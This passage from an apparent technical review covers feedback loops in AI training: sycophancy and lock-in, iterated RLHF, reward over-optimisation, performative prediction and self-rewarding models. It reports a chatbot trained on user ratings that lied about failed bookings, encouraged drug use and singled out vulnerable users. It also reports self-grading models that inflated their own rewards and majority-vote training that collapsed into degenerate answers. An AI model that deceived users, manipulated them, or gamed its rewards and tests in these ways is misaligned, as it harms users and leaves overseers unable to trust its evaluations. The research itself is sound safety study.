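Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training produces such strategies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers retrained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations with it, and repeated the process until user satisfaction stopped rising. The conversations began from 128,000 different prompts in four settings: therapy, booking travel, advice on risky choices, and politics.

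Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use when users wanted to hear that, claimed that failed bookings had gone through, and agreed with extreme political views. When only 2% of the therapy users would reward harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise those users and behaved well with the rest. Standard tests for toxicity and for **sycophancy**, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, often showed no deterioration.

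Much of this exploits preferences that the simulated users already had. The advice setting comes closest to Bob's case, because there the chatbot gained by changing what users did. These users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic. It shows that training can find the strategy when it raises reward, but leaves open how often it would do so with real people. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not rise significantly, so the experiments don't test the theory's prediction about long horizons.

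The attempted remedies worked poorly. Even when safety data made up 75% of the training data, it barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, though it improved scores on standard tests. When another model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling. The experiments used 2024 models and no human users, so they are better evidence about the incentive than about current products.

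### Effects on real users

Experiments with people have since tested parts of the loop. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either readily endorsed their behaviour or did not. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other participants did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Another experiment, in which 804 people read invented conflicts, found larger shifts in judgement in the same direction.

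This is good evidence that the same behaviour can change people's judgement and win their approval, which a harmful feedback loop requires. However, Cheng and colleagues did not retrain a chatbot on the ratings. They also measured opinions and intentions straight after the conversation, so the changes may not last. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes similar findings by Rathje and colleagues, whose participants became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes after talking to sycophantic chatbots, and rated the responses more highly. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes, however, that more agreement does not always bring more trust or better outcomes, and that much depends on the task and on how the chatbot expresses its agreement.

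*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of everyday use, used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the chatbot's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe problem, and it appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a thumbs up more often than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses also sometimes preferred the response with more potential for harm.

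The study mostly measures potential effects on users, because a transcript rarely shows what happened to them afterwards. Some did, including those of people who sent messages the chatbot had written and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The higher ratings are a reason for caution about training on them, but Sharma and colleagues accept that they might partly reflect a genuine wish to let someone else decide.

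### Lock-in between a model and its users

A model that learns from everyone and advises everyone could also change a whole population. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) analyse one language model and N − 1 users trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes noisy measurements, tells the model their current belief and receives its summary of everyone's beliefs. The model gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the model's summary a weight λ₂. Users treat the summary as independent evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs.

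With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the confidence that users send to the model comes back to each of them multiplied by 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. They take this for new evidence and send it round again. The recycled confidence grows exponentially while real measurements accumulate only at a steady rate, so early errors never wash out. With both weights at 0.05 the multiplier is 0.25, the echo dies away, and everyone converges on the truth. Qiu and colleagues prove that the dividing line is

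(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

Above that threshold, the group has zero probability of converging on the truth. This result depends on people failing to discount their own beliefs when the AI repeats them back, and the paper notes that fact-checking and sources of knowledge independent of users would work against this.

The researchers also used a language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised their own views. On all four controversial topics, opinions converged near one extreme. This result may reflect how that language model responds to authority as much as how people do.

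Qiu and colleagues' real-world evidence comes from about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations on a public site. On the main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward each of the three times the site switched to a new version of a model. Among the heaviest users, the effect was negative on all six measures of variety but statistically significant on only two. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and can't rule out other causes. People may also write about fewer topics without having changed their values, so the data only weakly support lock-in.

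### Which preferences should count

Some authors would give priority to preferences that people had before the influence or would endorse on reflection. Their best argument is that if later approval is enough, any manipulation that wins approval is justified. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference that a system has induced is not the same as serving a commitment that someone holds knowingly, endorses on reflection and can still revise. It asks whether people have real options, understand the consequences and can refuse or leave. On this view, Alice's contentment would not be enough, especially if her assistant had made it harder for her to reconsider. Sharma and colleagues go further, arguing that people must discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its judgement for theirs may disempower them even if it means well.

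Some members of the public share the worry. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively tries to influence users, though the other 82% did not necessarily approve of it. Those who opposed it mainly wanted to make their own decisions or wanted AI to be impartial.

The opposing argument is that some induced change is learning. People go to teachers and therapists partly to change, and a tutor that had to preserve a student's initial tastes would be a poor one. The absence of the system is not a neutral baseline either, because Diana's phone already influences her while she scrolls. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that preferences naturally change and proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift them. Designers would measure how far a person's expected preferences with the system differ from those under a baseline, then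 cap both the total difference over a period and the shift in any single step.

Such a cap depends on the size of a change, not on whether the change is good. Bob and Diana have the same numbers, so if designers measured distance the same way for both, a cap tight enough to protect Bob would also stop Diana's trainer.

The two cases probably differ in how the change came about. Diana may have signed up for a trainer knowing that she would sometimes resent it, while Bob never asked anyone to convert him. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a DR-MDP can record a wish like Diana's only indirectly, and suggest letting people score the change from one set of preferences to another. This would let Diana consent, even when tired, to nudges she dislikes. But a system could also influence people's views about being influenced, so designers would still have to decide when to ask for those views.

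## Retraining the reward model between rounds of optimisation

A reward model can become outdated as the policy changes, even if people's preferences stay the same. Developers therefore collect new judgements and refit the reward model, often several times. Each refit uses new evidence, but that evidence comes from a policy shaped by the previous reward model.

### The cycle

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write out the process as an algorithm.

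1. Start with a chatbot that has learned from examples of good responses. This is the base policy.
2. Have the current policy write two responses to each of a set of prompts.
3. Ask people which response they prefer.
4. Fit a reward model to these comparisons. If it gives the two responses scores r₁ and r₂, its predicted probability that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). Fitting adjusts the scores to make the actual choices as likely as possible.
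5. Train the policy to score highly on the reward model.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new policy.

Only differences between scores matter. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance.

Step 5 usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measures how differently two policies assign probability to possible responses, and is zero when the policies are identical. Wolf and colleagues trace the practice of repeating the cycle to a 2022 chatbot project by Bai and colleagues, whose reward models were unreliable on the best responses because the data contained too few of them.

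### How far a policy can follow one reward model

Measuring over-optimisation takes many judgements, and human judgements are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of them. They then trained policies on the proxies and tracked the gold score, which they treated as the truth.

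The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the policy kept improving by the proxy's standard. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the score peaks at about 3.1 when d is about 10, falls to 2.0 by d = 20 and reaches zero at d = 28.

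Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger policy started with a higher score but over-optimised by about the same amount. The KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for how the result depends on the number of comparisons.

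The formula also gives a forecast for retraining. Suppose the developers replace the proxy k times and the policy covers a distance of d/k in each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total is k times the gain from one round:

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. In the invented example, covering a distance of 20 in one round yields 2.0, while four rounds of 5 yield about 2.6 each, or 10.3 in total. Each extra round adds less, from 4.2 for the second to 1.7 for the fourth. Gao and colleagues had not tested either assumption, and they expected the formula to fail for very short rounds.

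### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of the full cycle at a small scale. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their proxies had 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion supplied the judgements. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. They varied what carried over from one round to the next and repeated nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

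| What carries over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The newest only, a fixed-size sample from every round, or all of them | Keeping all of them gave the highest gold scores |
| Reward models | The newest only, a combination of the scores from all rounds, or one model with averaged parameters | Similar results with the smaller reward models |
| Policy | The newest policy, a blend of it with its own starting point, or the base policy | Restarting from the base policy was the most reliable |

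After one round, policies very far from the base policy, with a KL divergence above about 200, had negative gold scores. After four rounds, policies at the same distance had positive gold scores, regardless of which comparisons the reward model was trained on. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every variant.

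Keeping all the comparisons may have worked better only because it meant having four times as many by the last round. But variants that kept the number constant still did much better than a single round, so new comparisons evidently help even when they replace old ones.

Errors in the policy were harder to remove than errors in the reward model. When each round continued from the newest policy, that policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Long training had left its responses with too little variety for it to improve. Policies that restarted from the base policy and used the same kind of sampled data improved every round. Blending gave steady gains on average but couldn't fix the worst runs.

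The flattening after three rounds resembles the forecast by Gao and colleagues, but it doesn't test their formula, because the most successful policies started again from the initial policy each round. Their distances from it therefore did not accumulate across rounds, and their reward models improved as more data was collected.

Measured against the gold model, these revisions were corrections, not value drift. The experiment could not have detected drift away from what people want, because the gold model both judged the responses and defined which were better. Gao and colleagues point out that real judges may prefer a response that only appears to match their intentions. Their example is a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. More judgements from the same people might not have exposed this.

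### Responses that nobody judges

Casper and colleagues warned that people can't correct the score of a response they no longer see. Suppose a chatbot can answer in a plain style, worth 2 to the judges, or a chatty style, worth 1. The reward model correctly scores chatty answers at 1 but scores plain ones at only 0.5. A policy that optimises hard will produce only chatty answers, so people will judge only those. Their judgements will confirm the score of 1 and provide no evidence about plain answers. Refitting the reward model will therefore leave the policy at the worse style, however many judgements people make.

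If the reward model had instead overrated chatty answers, scoring them 3, the policy would have produced plenty of them and the judges would have brought the score down. Retraining on current outputs therefore tends to correct overrating more reliably than underrating. Keeping the first round's comparisons helps correct both errors, since the base policy probably produced some answers in each style.

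Overrated responses can survive as well. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, start from the fact that ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed while it improves the policy, although the policy's responses will help to determine the next reward model. They derive the term that ordinary training leaves out. In a simplified version, for a reward model that learns numerical scores, the term for response y to prompt x is

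−(r(x, y) − U(x, y)) × ‖∇r(x, y)‖²

Here r is the reward model's score, U is the response's true value, and the last factor measures how sensitive the score is to the reward model's parameters. The term is negative for overrated responses and positive for underrated ones. Adding it to the reward steers the policy away from overrated responses before the judges have marked them down. Without it, the policy can exploit the reward model's errors and produce data that reinforce them, which Gauthier and colleagues call "alignment collapse".

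In a simulation demonstrating this, the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space where the true value peaked at one location. The reward model was a small neural network retrained on the 50 most recent samples. The ordinary policy moved towards the peak and then drifted away, while the corrected policy stayed there. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values, and a larger reward model made ordinary training considerably better.

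The researchers also trained a chatbot with 1 billion parameters for 500 rounds, with another small language model as the judge. An independent model then compared the resulting chatbots on 817 questions that test truthfulness. One correction used the judge's real preferences, which developers would not normally have for every response. It won 63% of the comparisons with ordinary training that were not ties. A more practical correction, which estimated the errors from changes in the reward model's own scores, had a modest advantage, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. These comparisons show that the correction helps, but not that ordinary retraining made the chatbot worse than it was at the start.

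The correction also depends on accurate judges. Its exact form gives the policy credit for responses that will raise its future scores, much as the child in the career example gained by choosing which parent to ask. If the judges favour flattery, flattering responses look underrated until the reward model learns to score them as highly as the judges do, and the correction encourages the policy to produce them.

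### When retraining converges

The main convergence result comes from *Performative Prediction*. Wolf and colleagues note that repeated feedback training fits its framework. The theorem uses three numbers.

- **Sensitivity, ε.** If the model's parameters change by one unit, the data distribution moves by at most ε. The distance between two distributions is the least work it would take to reshape one into the other, as if they were piles of earth.
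- **Smoothness, β.** If the parameters or the data change by one unit, the slope of the loss changes by at most β.
- **Strong convexity, γ.** The loss curves upwards by at least γ everywhere, like a bowl with no flat regions, so there is only one best model for any given data.

Suppose two deployed models differ by one unit. Their data then differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss curves by at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most εβ/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by no more than εβ/γ. If this is below 1, meaning that

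ε < γ/β

then retraining converges to a single fixed point from any start. With a factor of one half, ten rounds reduce the remaining distance about a thousandfold.

Retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions is missing. Suppose the loss is yθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1, and deploying θ produces the outcome y = εθ. For a fixed outcome, this loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature. Deploying θ = 1 makes y positive, so retraining picks θ = −1 to minimise the loss. Deploying −1 makes y negative, so retraining picks 1 again. The model alternates between the two forever, however small ε is.

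### A single number, retrained

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a simple case that suits the video site. The site predicts how long visitors will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which changes how long people watch. If c is the watch time without this influence and s is the effect of each predicted minute, retraining gives

xₜ₊₁ = c + s·xₜ

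For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the theorem requires s to be between −1 and 1. A negative s would mean that prominence puts viewers off. With c = 1 minute, the predictions start from the undisturbed value and change as follows.

| s | First four predictions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Stays at 1 |
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | Settles at 2 |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | Settles at 2/3 |
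| 1.2 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | Grows without limit |

The fixed point is c/(1 − s). When s is 0.5, the site ends up predicting 2 minutes and visitors watch for 2 minutes, so a check of predictions against outcomes would find no error, even though half of that time comes from the site's own promotion.

The original theory also shows that a fixed point lies within 2Lε/γ of the model with the lowest loss on the data it produces, where L is the most that the loss can change when the data move by one unit. This limit can be too loose to help. In the example by Miller and colleagues, where retraining converges to the worst model, L and γ are both 1 if the parameter stays between −1 and 1, and ε is 0.75. The limit is then 1.5, while the best and worst models are only 1 apart.

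The model with the lowest loss may not be what anyone wants either. *Performative Prediction* illustrates this with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the forecast. If, for example, the chance of heads is 60% plus a fifth of the forecast, retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, which is accurate. The lowest squared error comes from forecasting 83%, although the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. Overstating the chance of heads makes heads more likely, which makes the coin easier to predict.

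Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge even when s is above 1. With a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, the update becomes

xₜ₊₁ = (c + s·xₜ)/(1 + δ)

and for positive s it converges if s is below 1 + δ. With s = 1.2, a penalty of 1 leads to a prediction of 1.25 minutes and a penalty of 2 to about 0.56. The designers' choice of penalty therefore partly decides where the loop settles.

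If s is the same for every video, the settled predictions are all proportional to c, so the site ranks its videos correctly. If s differs between videos, the ranking can reverse. Without a penalty, a video with c = 1 and s = 0.2 settles at 1.25 minutes, while one with c = 0.8 and s = 0.5 settles at 1.6. The site then ranks the second video first, although people would watch it for less time without promotion.

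Hardt also shows how to recover the undisturbed value from two rounds of retraining. In the diverging case, the predictions 1, 2.2 and 3.64 rise by 1.2 and then by 1.44. The ratio of these changes gives s = 1.2, and subtracting 1.2 × 1 from 2.2 gives c = 1. The site could therefore stop after two rounds and correct for its influence, provided that c and s had not changed. It would still have to decide whether c is worth pursuing, because c might reflect a video's quality, as Hardt suggests, but could equally reflect an enticing title.

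### Why the theorem does not cover neural networks

Neural networks break the assumption of strong convexity. Very different parameters can fit the same data equally well, so a refit can produce a model far from the previous one even if the data have barely changed. Gauthier and colleagues also assume strong convexity but acknowledge that it does not hold globally for neural reward models. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of the problem by using a different definition of sensitivity, which allows the loss to be non-convex in the model's parameters.

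Low sensitivity is also doubtful, because a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the policy. Suppose the base policy is equally likely to give either of two responses, and one scores 0.001 more than the other. With a KL penalty of weight w, the best policy chooses the higher-scoring response with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.001/w)). That probability is barely more than 50% when w is 1, but about 99.995% when w is 0.0001, the weight that Wolf and colleagues used. If a refit reversed the difference in scores and training ran to the optimum, the policy would switch almost completely to the other response. Wolf and colleagues conclude that their loop generally fails the sensitivity condition.

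A stronger penalty would make the policy less sensitive but would also limit how much it can improve.

The theorem also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. But people who have used a chatbot for a year may judge it differently from newcomers. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the population's response depend on its current state as well as on the model, and give conditions under which retraining still converges. Their framework allows some groups to react to a new system faster than others.

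A real system that fails these conditions may not diverge. The best variants in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues improved without meeting them. But developers of such a system can't use the theorem to predict what a fifth or a fiftieth round would do.

### Updating one side more slowly

Two learners that adapt to each other can keep overshooting, because each responds to a version of the other that no longer exists. One remedy is to update one side much more slowly, so that it looks almost fixed to the other. *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (2026) states the classical version for two quantities x and y:

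xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ f(xₙ, yₙ) + noise

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + bₙ g(xₙ, yₙ) + noise

If the ratio aₙ/bₙ shrinks towards zero, x changes ever more slowly relative to y, and both converge under technical conditions on f, g and the noise. *Closing the Loop* (2025) applies this idea to one agent that recommends products and another that restocks them. The restocking agent learns faster, so it can treat the recommendations as nearly constant. The paper proves that the recommending agent converges, but in general it shows only that the restocking agent settles into a stable set that may contain more than one policy.

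Slow updates can cure overshooting but not an effect that reinforces itself, as the watch-time example shows. Suppose the site moves its prediction only a fraction a of the way to the newly fitted value. Each round then multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 1 − a(1 − s). With s = −1.2, full retraining gives 1, −0.2, 1.24 and −0.49, and the swings keep widening. (A negative watch time is impossible, so a real site would hit a limit.) Moving halfway each time gives 1, 0.4, 0.46 and 0.454, close to the fixed point of 0.4545. With s = 1.2, the multiplier is 1 + 0.2a, which exceeds 1 for every positive a, so smaller steps only slow the growth.

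Developers also have to decide how quickly to update the reward model relative to the policy. If the reward model changes slowly, the policy has time to optimise against a nearly fixed target, which is how the gold score fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. If the policy changes slowly, developers can update the reward model after each small change, but people then have to supply judgements almost continuously. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead feeds the policy's internal states to the reward model, which can then adapt while the policy trains.

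Updating the policy slowly does not guarantee a good result. Gauthier and colleagues analyse a setup in which the reward model trains almost to convergence between policy updates, and they find that ordinary training can still collapse.

### Selection pressure as a limited resource

Developers usually look at more than the reward model's score. Between rounds they may test the policy for deception or harmful advice, then discard or retrain the versions that fail. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has argued that selection against such alignment metrics is a finite resource.

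1. Every practical test misses some flawed models.
2. Discarding or retraining the models that fail favours anything that passes, including flaws that the test misses.
3. The remaining flaws are therefore mostly ones that the test can't detect, so a pass says less about them than it did before.
4. Developers have few tests with different blind spots, and building new ones takes time.

If all four hold, developers can apply only a limited amount of selection before good test results stop being evidence of a good model.

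Suppose 50 of 100 candidate models have a serious flaw. A test catches 40 of them and passes all the sound models. Discarding the failures leaves 60 models, of which 10, or one in six, are flawed. Running the same test again, or another test that misses the same flawed models, would remove none of the 10. A different test that also catches 80% of flawed models, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, would leave 2 flawed models out of 52.

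Retraining the models that fail a test can make the test less useful faster. Suppose 40 of 100 models fail, and 10 of the 60 that pass are also flawed. The developers retrain the 40 until they pass, but only half of them lose the flaw, and the other half keep it in a form that the test misses. All 100 models now pass, and 30 of them are flawed.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, supports part of this reasoning. It compares the mismatch between a reward model's original data and the optimised policy's outputs to adaptive data analysis. In that kind of analysis, analysts choose each new question after seeing earlier answers from the same data, which can lead them to false conclusions.

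Selecting on an imperfect measure can still improve the true value. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the true value plus independent noise. If the true value and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy is real on average, however hard developers select. In their experiments, gold scores eventually fell, so the errors in their reward models must have been more harmful than this kind of noise.

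Collecting new data is the most direct answer to the fourth premise. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, new comparisons repeatedly exposed errors that the previous reward model had missed, which suggests that developers can partly renew the resource. But the same gold model supplied every label. New samples can correct a reward model trained on too few responses or only outdated ones, but they repeat any mistake the judge makes consistently. Developers who replace human judges with the model itself may add labels without adding much independent evidence.

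The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to check the final system with human judgements held out from training, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. A held-out test stays useful as long as nobody uses it to choose or repair models. This is hard to sustain, because a developer who sees a failure will want to fix it and run the test again.

Repeated testing becomes less informative when developers repair failing models in ways that teach them to pass without removing the flaw. If the developers instead discard each failing model and train a new one from scratch, without using the test result to guide the changes, a pass on the tenth attempt is as informative as a pass on the first. In the example, one passing model in six would still be flawed.

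The disagreement therefore depends largely on how often repairs actually remove the flaw. With the numbers above, retraining the models that fail leaves a smaller share of flawed models than discarding them if more than five in six repairs succeed. Nobody has established that rate for current systems, and it probably varies with the flaw and the method of repair. In one discouraging case, a booking assistant trained by Williams and colleagues replaced one harmful behaviour with another when they filtered its training data.

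## Models that grade their own training data

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use a language model as the judge. If the judge is also the model being trained, every update to the policy changes the judge too. Training the policy therefore changes the reward function, even though nobody has decided to revise it and there is no new evidence about what people want.

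### The self-rewarding loop

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the version of this loop that later work built on. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A model wrote the gradings, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings.

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
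2. The current model writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model grades every response out of 5 on a written rubric, which covers relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The response's score is the average of three gradings.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these pairs, making the better response more likely relative to the worse one.
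6. The new model starts the next round as both writer and judge.

The initial fine-tuned model won 9.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4. One round of self-grading raised this to 15.4%, and a second raised it to 20.4%. The gains were smaller in mathematics and reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that self-grading mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

The model's judging also improved, mostly before the self-grading loop began. A model without the grading examples agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. Adding the examples, which came from human rankings, raised agreement to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-grading raised it to 81.7%.

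Responses also more than doubled in average length. Evaluators tend to favour long answers, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain some of the gain. They checked 50 prompts by hand and found the same trend as in GPT-4's evaluations. However, they ran no safety tests and left open whether more rounds would lead the model to exploit its own judge.

### Training the judge as well

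This loop doesn't train the model to grade better. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares two of its own gradings of the same response and picks the one it judges more accurate. DPO then trains the model on pairs of gradings as well as pairs of responses. To stop answers getting longer, the method uses the shortest of the top-scoring responses as the winner and the longest of the low-scoring ones as the loser.

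Four rounds of training raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop without the meta-judge reached 35.5%.

Meanwhile, the grading drifted. After one round of training, the meta-judge picked the grading with the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. When the two scores were equal, it picked whichever grading came first 88% of the time, up from 48%. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds. The researchers measured this on responses from the original model, so better writing can't explain the rise. The judge's agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement did not last into later rounds. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they blame the meta-judge's bias towards the first grading for preventing further progress.

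Higher scores do no harm if they preserve the order of the responses. For example, adding half a point to scores of 3 and 4 doesn't change which response wins. But the scale stops at 5, so scores of 4.6 and 4.9 could both become 5, and the model would then learn nothing from the pair. The judge partly avoided such ties by giving scores such as 4.75, although the rubric called for whole numbers.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model grade individual steps of a mathematical solution, because the earlier methods did poorly in mathematics. Much of the later work on problems with a definite answer drops the rubric and rewards a model when its answers agree with each other or when it is confident.

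### When the grade is the reward

In the self-rewarding loop, grades only rank responses, so a response gains nothing if the judge marks all of them generously. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tests a more direct arrangement, in which the grade a model gives itself is its reward. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The name comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food.

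Africa and Ting first prove that the incentive exists. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, honest work earns at most r on average, with r below 1, and the agent can always claim a reward of 1. Claiming it at every step earns 1/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. An agent that works honestly for one step and then always claims 1 earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 − r less. The best policy therefore never does honest work. The proof doesn't show that training will find this policy, so they run an experiment.

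Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were trained for 500 rounds on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. The experiment had three conditions.

| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

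When Llama summarised news in the Selfgrade condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the control model. Grade inflation on summaries (the average grade minus the average external score) was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. Both conditions used the same grading prompt, so control over the reward accounts for the extra 0.37. In the Selfgrade condition, inflation was only about 0.20 on film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. The Honest models showed almost no inflation on reviews and arithmetic, or graded themselves too low.

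Some of the 0.55 may not be overconfidence. ROUGE, the external score for summaries, measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. This limitation doesn't affect the difference between the two conditions or the drop in quality from 0.20 to 0.05.

A model can also learn the task while inflating its grades, as Mistral did when it still got about 75% of the arithmetic right. These are small models with a very easy way to cheat, so the effect sizes may not carry over to larger ones. Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when the grades don't set its reward, for example to influence whether developers deploy it.

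### Rewards from majority votes and confidence

A model rewarded for agreeing with itself has to earn a high grade through consistent answers and can't simply write one down. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and used the most common final answer as the label. Solutions with that answer earned a reward of 1 and the others 0, and reinforcement learning updated the model before the next vote.

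At its best, self-grading roughly doubled the model's accuracy on held-out competition problems with each of the three training sets. On two of the sets, it did about as well as training on the correct answers. The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. Accuracy on it peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what training with correct answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. As accuracy collapsed, the model's reward jumped, and its outputs became near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

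A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model doing this on science questions. Asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. It earned full reward both times.

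In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared majority voting with four rewards for confidence. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on DAPO. Accuracy rose and then fell under every method. They tuned the settings extensively, including the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

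The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and a response of 100 tokens scores 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over the response, and the model learned to repeat predictable text. Majority voting and self-certainty, which compares the model's predictions with a uniform guess, declined most slowly.

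Collapse also depended on the number of problems. Training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with only 30 problems, the model soon answers each one consistently, so all its solutions to a problem earn the same reward and it has nothing left to learn from. With a large set, they suggest, the model keeps meeting problems it answers inconsistently, and giving the same answer to every problem is an easy way to remove the inconsistency.

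Many researchers therefore train on the test problems without seeing the answers. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, report that majority-vote training on test problems raised scores by an average of 20.4 points across 42 combinations of model and benchmark. But training on a small set is not always safe. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model whose majority answers to the AIME25 competition problems were almost all wrong. During training, its agreement with itself rose towards 100% and its accuracy fell to zero.

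### Why agreement helps before it hurts

He and colleagues analyse what voting does to a single problem. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. If each round optimises fully, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the previous round's model, the new probability is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

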